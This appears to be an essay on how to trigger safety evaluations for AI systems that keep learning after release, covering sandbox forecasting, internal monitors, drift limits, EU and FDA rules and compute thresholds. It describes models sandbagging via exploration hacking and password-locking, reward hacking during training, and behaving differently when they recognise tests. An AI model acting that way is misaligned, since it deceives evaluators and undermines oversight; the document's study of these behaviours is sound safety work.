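A system that can recognise a test might also perform badly on purpose. Learning tests are more vulnerable to this than ordinary tests because the system helps choose its own experience. It could avoid trying the actions that would teach it a dangerous skill, and its learning curve would then be flat. Researchers call this exploration hacking.

In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt and other researchers trained models to do badly unless the prompt contained a password. Further training on a few good examples often brought the hidden ability back, even without the password. This suggests that evaluators should let one copy of a system direct its own practice, train a second copy on good solutions, and compare the two. If the second copy did much better, the system would be either bad at finding good solutions alone or holding back, but the comparison wouldn't show which. The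 researchers had deliberately trained these models to do badly, and a hidden ability might be harder to bring out in a model that was actively trying to hide it.

### Slow learners and short tests

METR's RE-Bench, from 2024, gave AI agents and human experts the same seven research engineering tasks. With two hours for each task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours in total, they scored twice as high as the agents. Those agents are now very old, but the length of a test can still change which of two learners scores higher.

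Chance can also hide slow learning. In the invented table, System C rises from 15 to 20 in its first ten hours. If the test has 100 independent tasks, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is

√(0.15 × 0.85 / 100 + 0.20 × 0.80 / 100) ≈ 0.054

The standard error is about 5.4 points, so a gain of 5 could easily be luck. With 1,000 tasks it would fall to 1.7 points, and the same gain would be hard to attribute to luck.

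The design of ARC-AGI-3 makes it a poor test for slow learners. To save money, the foundation stops a system on any level once it has used five times the human number of actions. A system that finished at that point would earn only 4% under the scoring rule, so the cut-off barely changes the scores. But with the cut-off, the test can't show whether the system would have mastered the game after 50 times as many actions, which a safety evaluator would want to know.

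### Tools, settings and computing power

A model's score can also depend heavily on the software around it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of one game when the company let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. No leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level of that game.

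In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe software that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games in the official set-up and 95.35% with this software, with no change to its weights. The second figure is somewhat inflated, because the researchers used more reasoning to rerun games on which the model scored below 80, and kept the higher score. The public games are also easier than the private ones.

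Low scores are therefore hard to interpret. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend mainly on perception rather than planning. The foundation disagrees, because Claude Opus 4.6's score on a version of one game rose from zero to 97.1% when researchers gave it tools but didn't change how the game appeared to it. On another game, the same model scored zero with and without the tools, so a tool that helps a system learn one task may not help it learn another.

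For its official scores, the foundation avoids tools built specially for the test, since it wants to measure the model's general intelligence and not the ingenuity of the people who build tools for it. A safety evaluator, by contrast, wants to know what the model can do with such help, so if customers can add a memory and a planning program, the evaluator should add them too. The evaluator should also report the tools, computing power and number of attempts, because the learning curve depends on all of them.

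### From a measurement to a threshold

Each part of a learning curve could support a different decision. The score after practice is the simplest to use, because a developer can compare it with an existing capability threshold. If the threshold were 65, System C would need the stronger safeguards and System A would not, even though System A's starting score is four times System C's.

A developer could use the rate of improvement to decide when to test next. If System C improves steadily between its tests at 10 and 100 hours, it reaches 65 after about 91 hours of practice. If ordinary use gives each copy an hour of useful practice a day, a single copy would take about three months to become dangerous. Ten copies that pooled everything they learned might need only nine days, or longer if they kept learning the same things. The developer therefore needs to know how many copies will share their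 experience before using a laboratory rate to schedule tests.

Measuring retention could show whether the rule needs to apply, since a system that reliably forgets everything between sessions can be tested much like a frozen one. Measuring transfer could show which other skills need testing, and measuring how much human help the system needs could show what to withhold. If System C stops improving when nobody supplies a program that checks its attacks, the developer can slow its learning by keeping such programs away from it, though its users may have their own.

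ARC-AGI-3 is less suitable for a threshold because leading models already reach the top of its scale. The foundation plans a successor for early 2027, which will test whether systems can invent new ideas. PostTrainBench could support a narrower rule: once an agent can improve a model about as well as the model's developer can, a company should treat giving the agent access to its own weights as a decision to let it change itself.

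### Tests of dangerous skills

Few public tests measure learning in a dangerous skill. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. These scores don't show whether the model learned hacking quickly or would get better at it with use.

The closest test comes from *Dynamic Risk Assessment for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025), a study led by Boyi Wei at Princeton. The researchers measured how much an attacker could improve a hacking agent with little computing power and no help from a stronger model. They tested the agent on InterCode CTF, a set of exercises in which it has to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text. Using the equivalent of eight hours on one H100 chip, they raised its success rate by more than 40% relative to its starting rate. Their methods included giving the agent more attempts,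 improving its prompts and training the model on its own successful solutions.

This does measure learning of a dangerous skill, and it cost very little. However, the exercises are much easier than attacks on defended networks, and the agent had limited learning autonomy because people chose the methods of improvement. The researchers also did not tie the gain to a threshold in any company's policy.

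## Detecting a dangerous course of learning early

A learning curve from a laboratory shows how one system changed under conditions its evaluators chose. After release, a million copies of the coding assistant might each learn from a different programmer, and the developer would want to know which copies were becoming dangerous in time to stop them. A drift limit can't guarantee that warning, because it triggers a new test only after a copy has changed.

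Researchers have forecast some changes in small models under controlled conditions, but not yet in a general-purpose product over months of use. The most complete plan for doing that is still a proposal.

### Letting copies learn in a sandbox

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose a two-part plan. Before release, evaluators let copies of the system learn in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, to map the kinds of behaviour it can develop. After release, a monitor uses the sandbox results to predict how each copy's behaviour will develop.

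For the coding assistant, the sandbox would work like this:

1. Evaluators start many copies from the version the company plans to release.
2. They give the copies different kinds of experience. Some copies work through a script, such as six months of requests from security researchers. Others work for simulated programmers who react to their answers. If the product can choose its own tasks, some copies do that too.
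3. The copies get feedback from fixed rules, from simulated users or from reviewing their own work. They learn from it just as the product would, by writing notes, changing their weights or both.
4. At regular intervals, evaluators switch the learning off and test what each copy can do and what it tends to do, for example how well it finds software flaws and how often it refuses to write malware. Then they switch the learning back on.

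Each copy's results, in order, show its trajectory. Scripts let evaluators compare conditions exactly or attack the system. Simulated users are more realistic because the assistant's answers affect what they ask next. Tasks that each copy chooses for itself are the hardest to cover, since two copies may soon be doing quite different work.

Gong and colleagues suggest that evaluators report a copy's final state and also the highest risk it reached, the time until it first failed, how long the unsafe behaviour lasted and how long recovery took. A copy that was dangerous in weeks three to five could look safe when tested in week six.

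### Turning trajectories into forecasts

The trajectories then become training data for the monitor, which is a machine-learning program. One training example might consist of a copy's state in week four, the work it did over the next four weeks, and its test results in week eight. With enough examples, the monitor could learn to predict the test results from the copy's earlier state and its work. The developer could then use the monitor on a real copy to get a forecast, such as a 20% chance that the copy will cross a hacking threshold within a month.

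Such forecasts need calibrated probabilities. If the monitor gives each of 1,000 copies a 20% chance of crossing the threshold, about 200 should cross it. Pacchiardi and colleagues also want the monitor to raise an alarm when a copy becomes harder to predict, or when someone seems to be steering it towards bad behaviour.

They rely mainly on the sandbox for ordinary use, because it shows how often normal work leads to trouble. They rely mainly on the monitor against attackers, because an attacker can choose experience that no evaluator thought of.

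### What 3,000 clean runs would establish

Suppose evaluators run 3,000 copies through the sandbox and none becomes dangerous. If each copy has a probability *p* of failing, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)<sup>3000</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/3000</sup> ≈ 0.001

The true rate could therefore be as high as about 0.1%. At that rate, a million copies would include about 1,000 dangerous ones. Evaluators would need about three million clean runs to lower the bound to one in a million.

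The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, that they represent real use, and that the tests catch every failure. Learning systems can break all of these assumptions:

- Runs that share a simulated user are not independent. If the 3,000 runs used only 30 simulated users, and every run with the same user turned out the same way, the evaluators would really have 30 results. The upper bound would be about 9.5%, or 95,000 copies in a million.
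- Real use may last longer than the sandbox runs, so a sudden change like the one in Shao and colleagues' customer service agent could come after the runs end.
- Users' work changes, and attackers look for experience that the sandbox left out.
- If the tests catch only half of the failures, the upper bound doubles to 0.2%.

Copies that pool what they learn may all fail together. With a million copies, a failure rate of 0.1% could then mean a 1 in 1,000 chance that all of them become dangerous, which is much worse than 1,000 separate failures.

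Evaluators can learn more from runs without failures by measuring how close each one came to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each request would get a harmful answer, even when the model usually refused it. They then used the riskiest requests in a small sample to predict the highest risk in a much larger one. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

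*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) likewise used 30% of 7,725 requests to approximate the worst-case risk in the rest. Both methods assume that later requests resemble the tested ones, so they would need adapting for systems whose answers change as they learn.

### Making the experience realistic

OpenAI has tested a way to make simulated use more like real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying information and had a new model write the next reply. They used the share of bad replies to predict how often the new model would misbehave after release.

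Across three releases and 20 kinds of misbehaviour, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But the method seriously underestimated one kind of reward hacking in GPT-5.4, predicting 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies when the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Its forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming the previous model's rates would continue. They did better on the kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed most, which are the ones a developer most needs to predict.

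This is good evidence that recorded conversations can make a test more realistic. But Williams and colleagues generated only one new reply per conversation, from a model that wasn't learning. A sandbox for a learning system would have to simulate months of replies, each of which could change what the user asked next and what the system learned.

### When a system recognises the sandbox

Good behaviour in a sandbox is weaker evidence of safety if the system behaved well because it recognised a test. *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control simulated robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which its reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39% of the other hazardous episodes. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so the suspicion may not have caused the whole gap.

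Tests can also overstate the danger. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave worse in a simulation because it expects no real consequences. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, distinguishes recognising a test from acting differently because of it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes mixed results on whether recognising a test changes behaviour, including one study in which adding or removing a model's stated suspicions barely changed its answers.

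Evaluators therefore can't correct sandbox results by a fixed amount, but they can make the sandbox more realistic, as Williams and colleagues did. GPT models suspected they were being tested about as often in the team's simulated conversations as in real use, and far less often than in traditional tests.

### When small differences grow

Even a realistic sandbox may not support long forecasts. Weather forecasters understand the equations that govern the atmosphere, but a tiny error in today's measurements can grow until the forecast for next month is useless. Pacchiardi and colleagues think learning systems could behave similarly. Two assistants that differ by one stored note might handle the next task differently, learn different lessons from it and become less and less alike.

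Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every week, and the forecast is useful until the error reaches 100 times its starting size. It then lasts

log<sub>2</sub>(100) ≈ 6.6 weeks

If prediction errors double every week, evaluators who measured the starting state ten times as precisely could predict only log<sub>2</sub>(10), or about 3.3, weeks further ahead.

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, measured this kind of sensitivity in neural networks. They made two identical copies of an image-recognition network, changed the weights of one slightly, and trained both on the same data in the same order. Changing a single weight at the very start of training was enough to make the copies end up as different networks. The same small changes had much less effect when made 0.5% of the way through training.

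Networks that had already completed a first round of training were far more stable, which is encouraging because companies release trained models. But more early training sometimes made language models less stable during further training. The differences between networks also didn't grow exponentially, so the comparison with weather may exaggerate the problem. Kwok and colleagues didn't test whether the diverging networks differed in safety, and two assistants with quite different weights could refuse the same requests.

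### More than one place to end up

An assistant that learns might settle into any of several stable patterns of behavior, depending on where it starts, just as a ball rolling over hilly ground may settle in any of several valleys. Mathematicians call such stable end states attractors. One copy of the assistant could store many examples of completed requests, consult them, complete more requests and store those too. Another could build up examples of careful refusals in the same way. If every copy tested in a sandbox settled into careful refusals, evaluators might never discover the other end state.

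A rare end state is easy to miss. If one copy in 10,000 ends up in it, 3,000 independent runs have about a 74% chance of not finding it:

0.9999<sup>3000</sup> ≈ 0.74

About 100 copies in a million would still end up there.

Stable end states already appear within single conversations. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026), two copies of the same model debated a controversial topic for 20 turns. Each model's debates ended with their own recognisable style and content, whatever the topic. When the researchers repeated some debates three times, the endings were similar. Ko and Geiping also describe Anthropic's finding that more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 drifted into a "spiritual bliss" state, moving from philosophical talk to expressions of gratitude and then to symbols.

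Such regularity should make forecasting easier. But when Ko and Geiping paired different models, the models pulled each other away from their usual end states, some much more strongly than others. A sandbox test with one kind of simulated user could therefore mispredict where the system would end up with another kind. Their study measured the content and style of the text rather than danger, and it covered only changes within a conversation, not lasting ones.

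Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that both obstacles are easier to demonstrate than to rule out. If two copies of a system diverge, that proves the system is sensitive to small differences, and if one copy reaches a new end state, that proves the system has more than one. Testing any number of copies without seeing either result can't prove that the system lacks these properties.

### Forecasting a sudden change within a conversation

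Pacchiardi and colleagues cite one existing forecasting model, which covers learning within a single session. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 example yes-or-no answers that fitted a certain character, such as a psychopath. They then measured how likely Llama was to answer a new question in character.

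They treat each example as evidence about which character the model should play. After *N* examples, the log odds of an answer in character are

*L*(*N*) = *b* + γ*N*<sup>1−α</sup>

Here *b* reflects how unlikely the character was at the start, γ the strength of each example, and α how quickly extra examples lose their effect. The character becomes more likely than not after

*N*\* = (−*b*/γ)<sup>1/(1−α)</sup>

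With the invented values *b* = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, this happens after 36 examples:

| Examples | Chance of an answer in character |
|---|---|
| 4 | 2% |
| 16 | 12% |
| 36 | 50% |
| 64 | 88% |
| 100 | 98% |

A tester who stopped after four examples would see almost no change, although each example had already moved the model closer to the switch.

The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities, and the predicted switching points had a correlation of 0.97 with the real ones. Bigelow and colleagues also altered the model's internal activity to push it towards or away from each character, and tested the formula on strengths of push they hadn't used to fit it. But they didn't test whether the first few examples alone could predict a later switch, so the results don't show that the method could give early warning. The experiments also covered only small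 models and mostly a choice between two characters, whereas a coding assistant can change in many ways at once.

### Forecasting when a model will start to cheat

The closest test of the full plan comes from research on reward hacking. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming problems that contained a loophole. They tried to predict when a model would exploit the loophole in at least half of its attempts.

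Deng and colleagues' simulator does not use the model's weights. For each problem, it tracks the probability that an attempt will be correct, cheat or do neither, and it learns from recorded runs how each batch of attempts changes those probabilities. They fitted it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used it to forecast the results of eight new training set-ups for a 4-billion-parameter model.

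The simulator's forecast of when widespread cheating typically starts was off by 11.3% on average. An estimate from five real runs of the same set-up was off by 23.5%, because repeated runs varied a lot. The simulator was also good at ranking the set-ups by risk, with a rank correlation of 0.85.

Models that cheated more at the start did not always become frequent cheaters sooner, so initial behaviour alone would have been a poor guide. This supports a central claim of those who want to look at how systems learn. The experiment also shows that researchers can forecast a larger model's bad behaviour from a smaller one's trajectories.

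Deng and colleagues knew the loophole, could detect its use, and drew every training problem from a known collection. The coding assistant's developer would lack these advantages, since users might bring the assistant unfamiliar work and it might develop a fault that nobody was measuring.

Another monitor predicts violations within a single task. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) studied how actions that are each safe can add up to a violation. Its monitor, built from 357 records of agents at work, caught 94.7% of violations, an average of 3.7 steps in advance. In communication tasks, an agent that had reached even a mild level of risk had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps, while in technical tasks the chance stayed below 5%.

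A few steps' warning may be enough to block an email, but this monitor predicts an agent's next actions rather than what it will learn. It also assumes that risk never falls during a task, whereas a learning system might become safer again.

### Watching features inside the model

A model's internal activity might reveal a change before its answers do. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) identified a "toxic persona" feature, which is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it pushed the model towards misaligned behaviour. A developer could track such a feature as a system learns.

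In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tracked seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. They identified the pattern of internal activity for harmlessness by comparing a model told to be safe with the same model told it had no safety constraints. During further training, they paused every ten steps, gave the model 115 neutral prompts and measured how far its activity had moved along each trait.

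The researchers tested the monitor on 468 saved versions of four models, which were trained on data not used to build the monitor. They called a version dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned. The monitor missed four of the 217 dangerous versions, or 1.8%, and wrongly flagged five of the 251 safe ones, or 2.0%.

These detection rates are excellent, but the monitor gave almost no advance warning. In 24 training runs that became dangerous, it raised the alarm before the behavioural test in four, at the same check in 16, and after it in four. It would mainly be useful for deciding which versions need a full test, since it takes few resources to run.

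A simple drift limit can mislead. In one comparison, harmless training moved a Llama model's internal activity 72% as far as dangerous training did. The monitor could still distinguish the two because it measured all seven traits, not just the total distance.

The monitor Nghiem and colleagues built was much less reliable outside its original conditions. On a larger Qwen model, it missed every dangerous version before they refitted it and 16.4% of them afterwards. It also failed on models that were already misaligned when training began. Continued learning could itself move a product outside the conditions the monitor was built for.

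Other researchers have found earlier signs of reward hacking. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) measured whether a model could identify when a wrong answer would still earn a reward. This ability appeared before sustained cheating. While the visible rate of cheating was still low, they used the measure to forecast when cheating would take hold and how severe it would be. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), the internal patterns for three concepts barely changed during training, even when the model learned to cheat, so a monitor built on the original model could keep working in that setting.

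The evidence is less consistent for emergent misalignment. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found occasional internal changes that did not reliably coincide with changes in behaviour. Some of the apparent misalignment and recovery in its experiments also came from differences in the length of the training answers. Developers would need to test an internal warning sign on their own products before relying on it.

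### Why most alarms could be false

Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms when danger is rare. Suppose 0.1% of a million copies are going wrong, and a monitor catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of healthy copies:

| | Copies | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Going wrong | 1,000 | 950 |
| Healthy | 999,000 | 9,990 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,940 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 alarms are correct, or about 9%, and the monitor misses 50 dangerous copies. At the error rates Nghiem and colleagues measured, about 5% of alarms would be correct. Nearly half of the versions in their test were dangerous, so false alarms were a much smaller problem there.

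The monitor would still be useful, because the developer could test 10,940 copies instead of a million. If a second test had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the monitor's, about 90% of the copies that failed both would really be going wrong. But two tests of the same system may well make the same mistakes. For example, a copy that had learned an unusual but harmless style of programming might fail both.

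This example also assumes the developer checks each copy only once. If the developer checked every copy weekly, and false alarms were independent from week to week, about 41% of healthy copies would set off at least one false alarm within a year. The error rates could also change, because the copies would keep learning after the developer measured the monitor's accuracy.

### Designing learners that are easier to forecast

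Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend starting with today's systems, such as agents with memories, to find out how serious these obstacles are. Developers could then choose learning methods that make forecasts more reliable. Few researchers have tested these proposals on deployed systems.

One is a stable update rule, which brings copies closer together when they have the same experience. For example, a system could combine 80% of its old setting with 20% of a new lesson. The gap between two copies that received the same lessons would shrink by a fifth with each update, to about 11% of its original size after ten. With this simple rule, however, the system would also gradually lose its older lessons.

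A developer could also limit how much experience a system accumulates. If forecasts were reliable for six weeks, a copy of the system could stop learning after six weeks until evaluators had tested it. *When Validation Stops Learning* (2026) warns that such a gate can look perfectly safe because it blocks every update. The developer should therefore report how many useful updates the gate blocks as well as how many harmful ones it admits.

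The third remedy is an automatic pause or rollback when a copy becomes hard to predict or moves towards behaviour that the sandbox didn't cover. Experiments on emergent misalignment suggest that a pause may sacrifice little useful learning. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), researchers tested models every five steps while training them to write insecure code. On average, the models had learned 93% of the task before broader misalignment appeared. But finding the right stopping point required frequent testing, and a useful skill may not always come before a harmful change. Rollback may also miss bad lessons that have already spread.

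A system that seeks novelty may reveal more of its possible end states in the sandbox, but small differences between copies may grow faster. A system that avoids surprises should be steadier, but it may get stuck in a bad habit.

### Alternatives to forecasting

Some critics may doubt that anyone can design a general-purpose learner without these obstacles. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that the critics could be right and say only experiments can settle the question. That is fair, but until those experiments have been run, a developer shouldn't assume that its forecasts will work.

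Another objection is that testing agents before release is already hopeless, because users can combine a model with tools and memories that its developer never saw. Pacchiardi and colleagues see this as another reason to study trajectories, since many of those combinations learn. But a company can't monitor copies that run on someone else's computers.

Others would rely on existing filters that block harmful outputs. These will still catch obvious cases, such as a request for known malware. But if the assistant learned a new way to attack a network, a filter might miss it, or might detect it only when the assistant was ready to use it.

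Sandbox testing has much in common with an existing method, in which testers train models further on dangerous tasks to see what they might become. Supporters of capability triggers could therefore say that the sandbox adds nothing new. But a sandbox imitates the experience a product is likely to have, and its results help predict what will happen to a particular copy after release.

The last alternative is to test a system fully after every update, as researchers do with programs that learn a series of well-defined tasks. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider this impossible for a general-purpose system that learns separately for each user. They are surely right about a million separate coding assistants, but their objection is weaker when all users share one model, as with Cursor's Composer, because the developer has only one course of learning to follow.

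## What each trigger would catch, miss and cost

A trigger can be made binding only if it is written so that a company and an inspector would apply it in the same way. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) cites a British government standard for this, under which "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree" on whether a system has reached a threshold.

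Capability thresholds don't always meet this standard. One of Pistillo's examples is "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons, a phrase from OpenAI's 2023 framework that reasonable people could read differently. An inspector could more easily check whether a system's weights changed last week, but a rule based on that could still catch the wrong systems.

### Five systems and three triggers

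The table applies a simple version of each trigger to five imaginary systems. The capability trigger fires if a system reaches a dangerous score at release or in a test every six months. The learning-autonomy trigger fires if a system runs most of its own learning and keeps the results. The measured-change trigger fires if a system's behaviour has changed too much since its last evaluation.

| System | Capability | Learning autonomy | Measured change |
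|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen frontier model that is good at hacking | Catches it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Chatbot with memory | Misses weaker refusals | Depends on who decides what it stores | Catches weaker refusals if the developer tests for them |
| Program that teaches itself a board game | Rightly ignores it | False alarm | Repeated false alarms while it learns |
| Small coding agent that trains itself | Misses it between tests | Catches it on the first day | Catches it if checks are frequent |
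| Film recommendation system updated daily | Rightly ignores it | Inspectors could disagree | Constant false alarms if every change counts |

The frozen model is the most serious miss, because it can help an attacker on the day of release. Neither of the other triggers would require safeguards for it, since it doesn't learn or change. Supporters of those triggers therefore want to add them to capability tests rather than replace the tests.

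With the chatbot, a capability test misses the kind of damage Shao and colleagues found in their coding agent, which refused far fewer malicious requests after storing notes from harmless work. The learning-autonomy trigger is hard to apply. If the model chooses which notes to save and when to use them, a strict inspector could conclude that it runs its own learning, and the trigger would then cover most popular chatbots.

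A measured-change rule would work better if the developer tested refusals, but it could still miss particular facts the system has stored, such as a password. Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish such facts from a system's general abilities and tendencies. A chatbot that has saved a customer's password can do something new with it, even if none of its test scores have changed.

AlphaGo Zero shows why learning autonomy is a poor trigger by itself. It ran more of its own learning than most systems and became superhuman at Go, but it could only choose where to put a stone. Regulators could exempt systems whose outputs can't affect anything outside a game. This would be easy to check for a Go program, but harder for an agent that plays games on an internet-connected computer.

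A learning trigger is meant for cases like the small coding agent. It might still be a false alarm, since the 9-billion-parameter model in Fan and colleagues' experiment ruined its own accuracy with the freedom it was given. Frequent checks could catch the agent without assuming that it will improve. In the earlier example, a hacking score starts at 20 and doubles every 14 days. With weekly checks and a 10-point limit on increases, the score would be within the limit after one week, at about 28, and over it after two, at 40. The developer would then have 14 days to respond before the score reached 80.

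Recommendation systems are the hardest case for a rule about learning. Engineers set the goal, such as maximising viewing time, and software does everything else, so two inspectors could reasonably disagree about how autonomous the learning is. The recommendations are also supposed to change every day. A developer could limit specific changes, such as a rise in violent films shown to children, but that is a different concern from the catastrophic risks that frontier safety policies cover.

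### How the EU AI Act treats learning

The EU's AI Act defines an AI system as one that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", and its preamble defines adaptiveness as the ability to learn and change during use. Because of the word "may", the definition also covers frozen systems. Adaptiveness alone doesn't trigger any duty under the Act.

If a high-risk system, such as software that ranks job applicants, keeps learning after release, its provider has to reduce the risk that biased outputs will feed into later learning. For example, a system that ranked women too low might later learn from hiring records that contained few women as a result.

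After a substantial modification, providers also have to repeat their conformity assessment, which checks that a system meets the Act's requirements. For a system that keeps learning, a change doesn't count as substantial if the provider planned it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documents. This is close to the measured-change position, except that the rule depends on whether the provider foresaw the change, not on how large it was.

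Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the EU has postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains that the EU only delayed the Act's excessive demands on high-risk systems instead of removing them.

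The Act treats general-purpose models separately. The European Commission can designate one as a systemic risk under the criteria in Annex XIII, even if its training took fewer than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. One criterion covers tests of what the model can do, including its "adaptability to learn new, distinct tasks" and its level of autonomy. The EU gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, according to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026).

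Annex XIII is the closest European law comes to a learning trigger, but it requires officials only to weigh adaptability alongside other factors, such as a model's size and number of users. The adaptability criterion also shares a weakness with a trigger based on ARC-AGI-3 scores, because it covers how well a model can learn but not whether its developer lets it keep what it learns.

The EU's code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 as a voluntary way to comply, comes closer to a working rule. It lists the abilities to learn new tasks and to self-improve among the possible sources of systemic risk. Companies that sign it must update a model's risk report if they have reason to think their case for the model's safety no longer holds, for instance because its capabilities have changed materially. They must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every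 six months, but can skip this if a model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed.

The exemption works like a rough drift rule, since developers of frozen models can often use it and developers of learning models usually can't. But the code sets no numerical limit on drift, and a developer who doesn't check for changes may sincerely believe there haven't been any.

### Medical devices that change according to a plan

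The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more precise rule. A company that sells an AI medical device normally needs new approval for a significant change. Since a 2022 change in the law, it can instead submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application, then make the planned changes without seeking approval again. Under the FDA's guidance, the plan has three parts.

1. **Description of modifications.** The maker lists the specific changes it intends to make. The maker of software that detects eye disease in photographs might plan to retrain it for a new type of camera.
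2. **Modification protocol.** The maker explains what data it will use, how it will retrain the software, which tests the new version has to pass, and how it will deliver the update. It might promise to release the update only if the software still detects at least 90% of cases on a fixed set of images.
3. **Impact assessment.** The maker sets out the benefits and risks of each change, and of the changes together, and explains how the protocol will control the risks.

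The FDA lets a device update automatically under such a plan, but the device must keep to its intended use. Software approved to detect eye disease can't gradually become software that diagnoses heart disease.

The method works for a narrow device because the maker knows what the device is for, can collect cases with known answers, and can describe improvements in advance. The maker of a general agent has none of these advantages. The developer of the weak coding assistant would have to list everything programmers might teach it, or write something like "the assistant will improve at programming", which would also cover learning to break into computers.

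Still, the developer could borrow part of the method by setting limits on how the assistant may change. A plan could let it learn a customer's programming style, provided its hacking score stays below a certain level and its refusal rate doesn't fall. The developer would commit to these drift bounds before release, when it has less reason to choose convenient ones.

### Counting training operations

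Lawmakers have mostly used computing power as a stand-in for danger, because a company can count the operations used in training before testing the model. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois that focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The California and New York laws apply to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

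On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below that line. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that some of these models pushed the frontier. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 adds in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that many were far below the line, and that since June Anthropic has wanted lawmakers to lower the threshold for large developers to 10<sup>25</sup>.

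McCandlish's disclosure is strong evidence against a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations as a measure of capability. It doesn't show that the EU's lower threshold fails, because McCandlish gave no figures for individual models. But any fixed threshold will become outdated. In *a rosetta stone for ai benchmarks*, Epoch AI estimates that developers need around six times less computing power each year to reach the same capability. At that rate, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train today would take about 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> next year and 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> the year after, which is below the EU's threshold.

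Some companies have moved faster than that. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), Magic, an AI company, reports that it matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open-weight model, with about 50 times fewer operations and for about $500,000. The company puts the number of operations at half of what GPT-3 needed in 2020, or roughly a sixtieth of the EU threshold. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), Caputo had already warned that laws relied too heavily on pretraining scale, because companies were finding other ways to improve their models. He also thought that gains from pretraining might be stalling, which now looks wrong.

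Training compute could in principle register some learning after release. California's law counts the operations a developer uses for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training. A common estimate for training is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Suppose a company trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 5 billion tokens of user feedback every five hours. Each update takes about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations, so the updates alone would total 10<sup>25</sup> operations after nearly two years and 10<sup>26</sup> after 19 years. The model might have become dangerous or stopped improving long before either date.

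Smaller learners would fall far short of the EU's training-compute threshold. The Mendel Gödel Machine's Polyglot run took about 40 hours on eight H100 chips, each of which can perform roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. That comes to at most 1.2 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations, so it would take more than 8,000 such runs to reach the threshold, even if every operation counted as training. An assistant that learns by taking notes does no training, so it adds nothing to the total.

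### A shared limit on pretraining loss

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants developers to measure what training achieves rather than how much computing power it takes. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), which OpenAI published on November 22, he proposes comparing models by pretraining loss. A language model predicts text one token at a time, and its loss is

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*<sub>i</sub>

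where *N* is the number of tokens in a test text and *p*<sub>i</sub> is the probability the model gave to the correct token at position *i*. Perplexity is e<sup>*L*</sup>. If a model gives every correct token a probability of 40%, its loss is 0.92. At 50%, its loss is 0.69.

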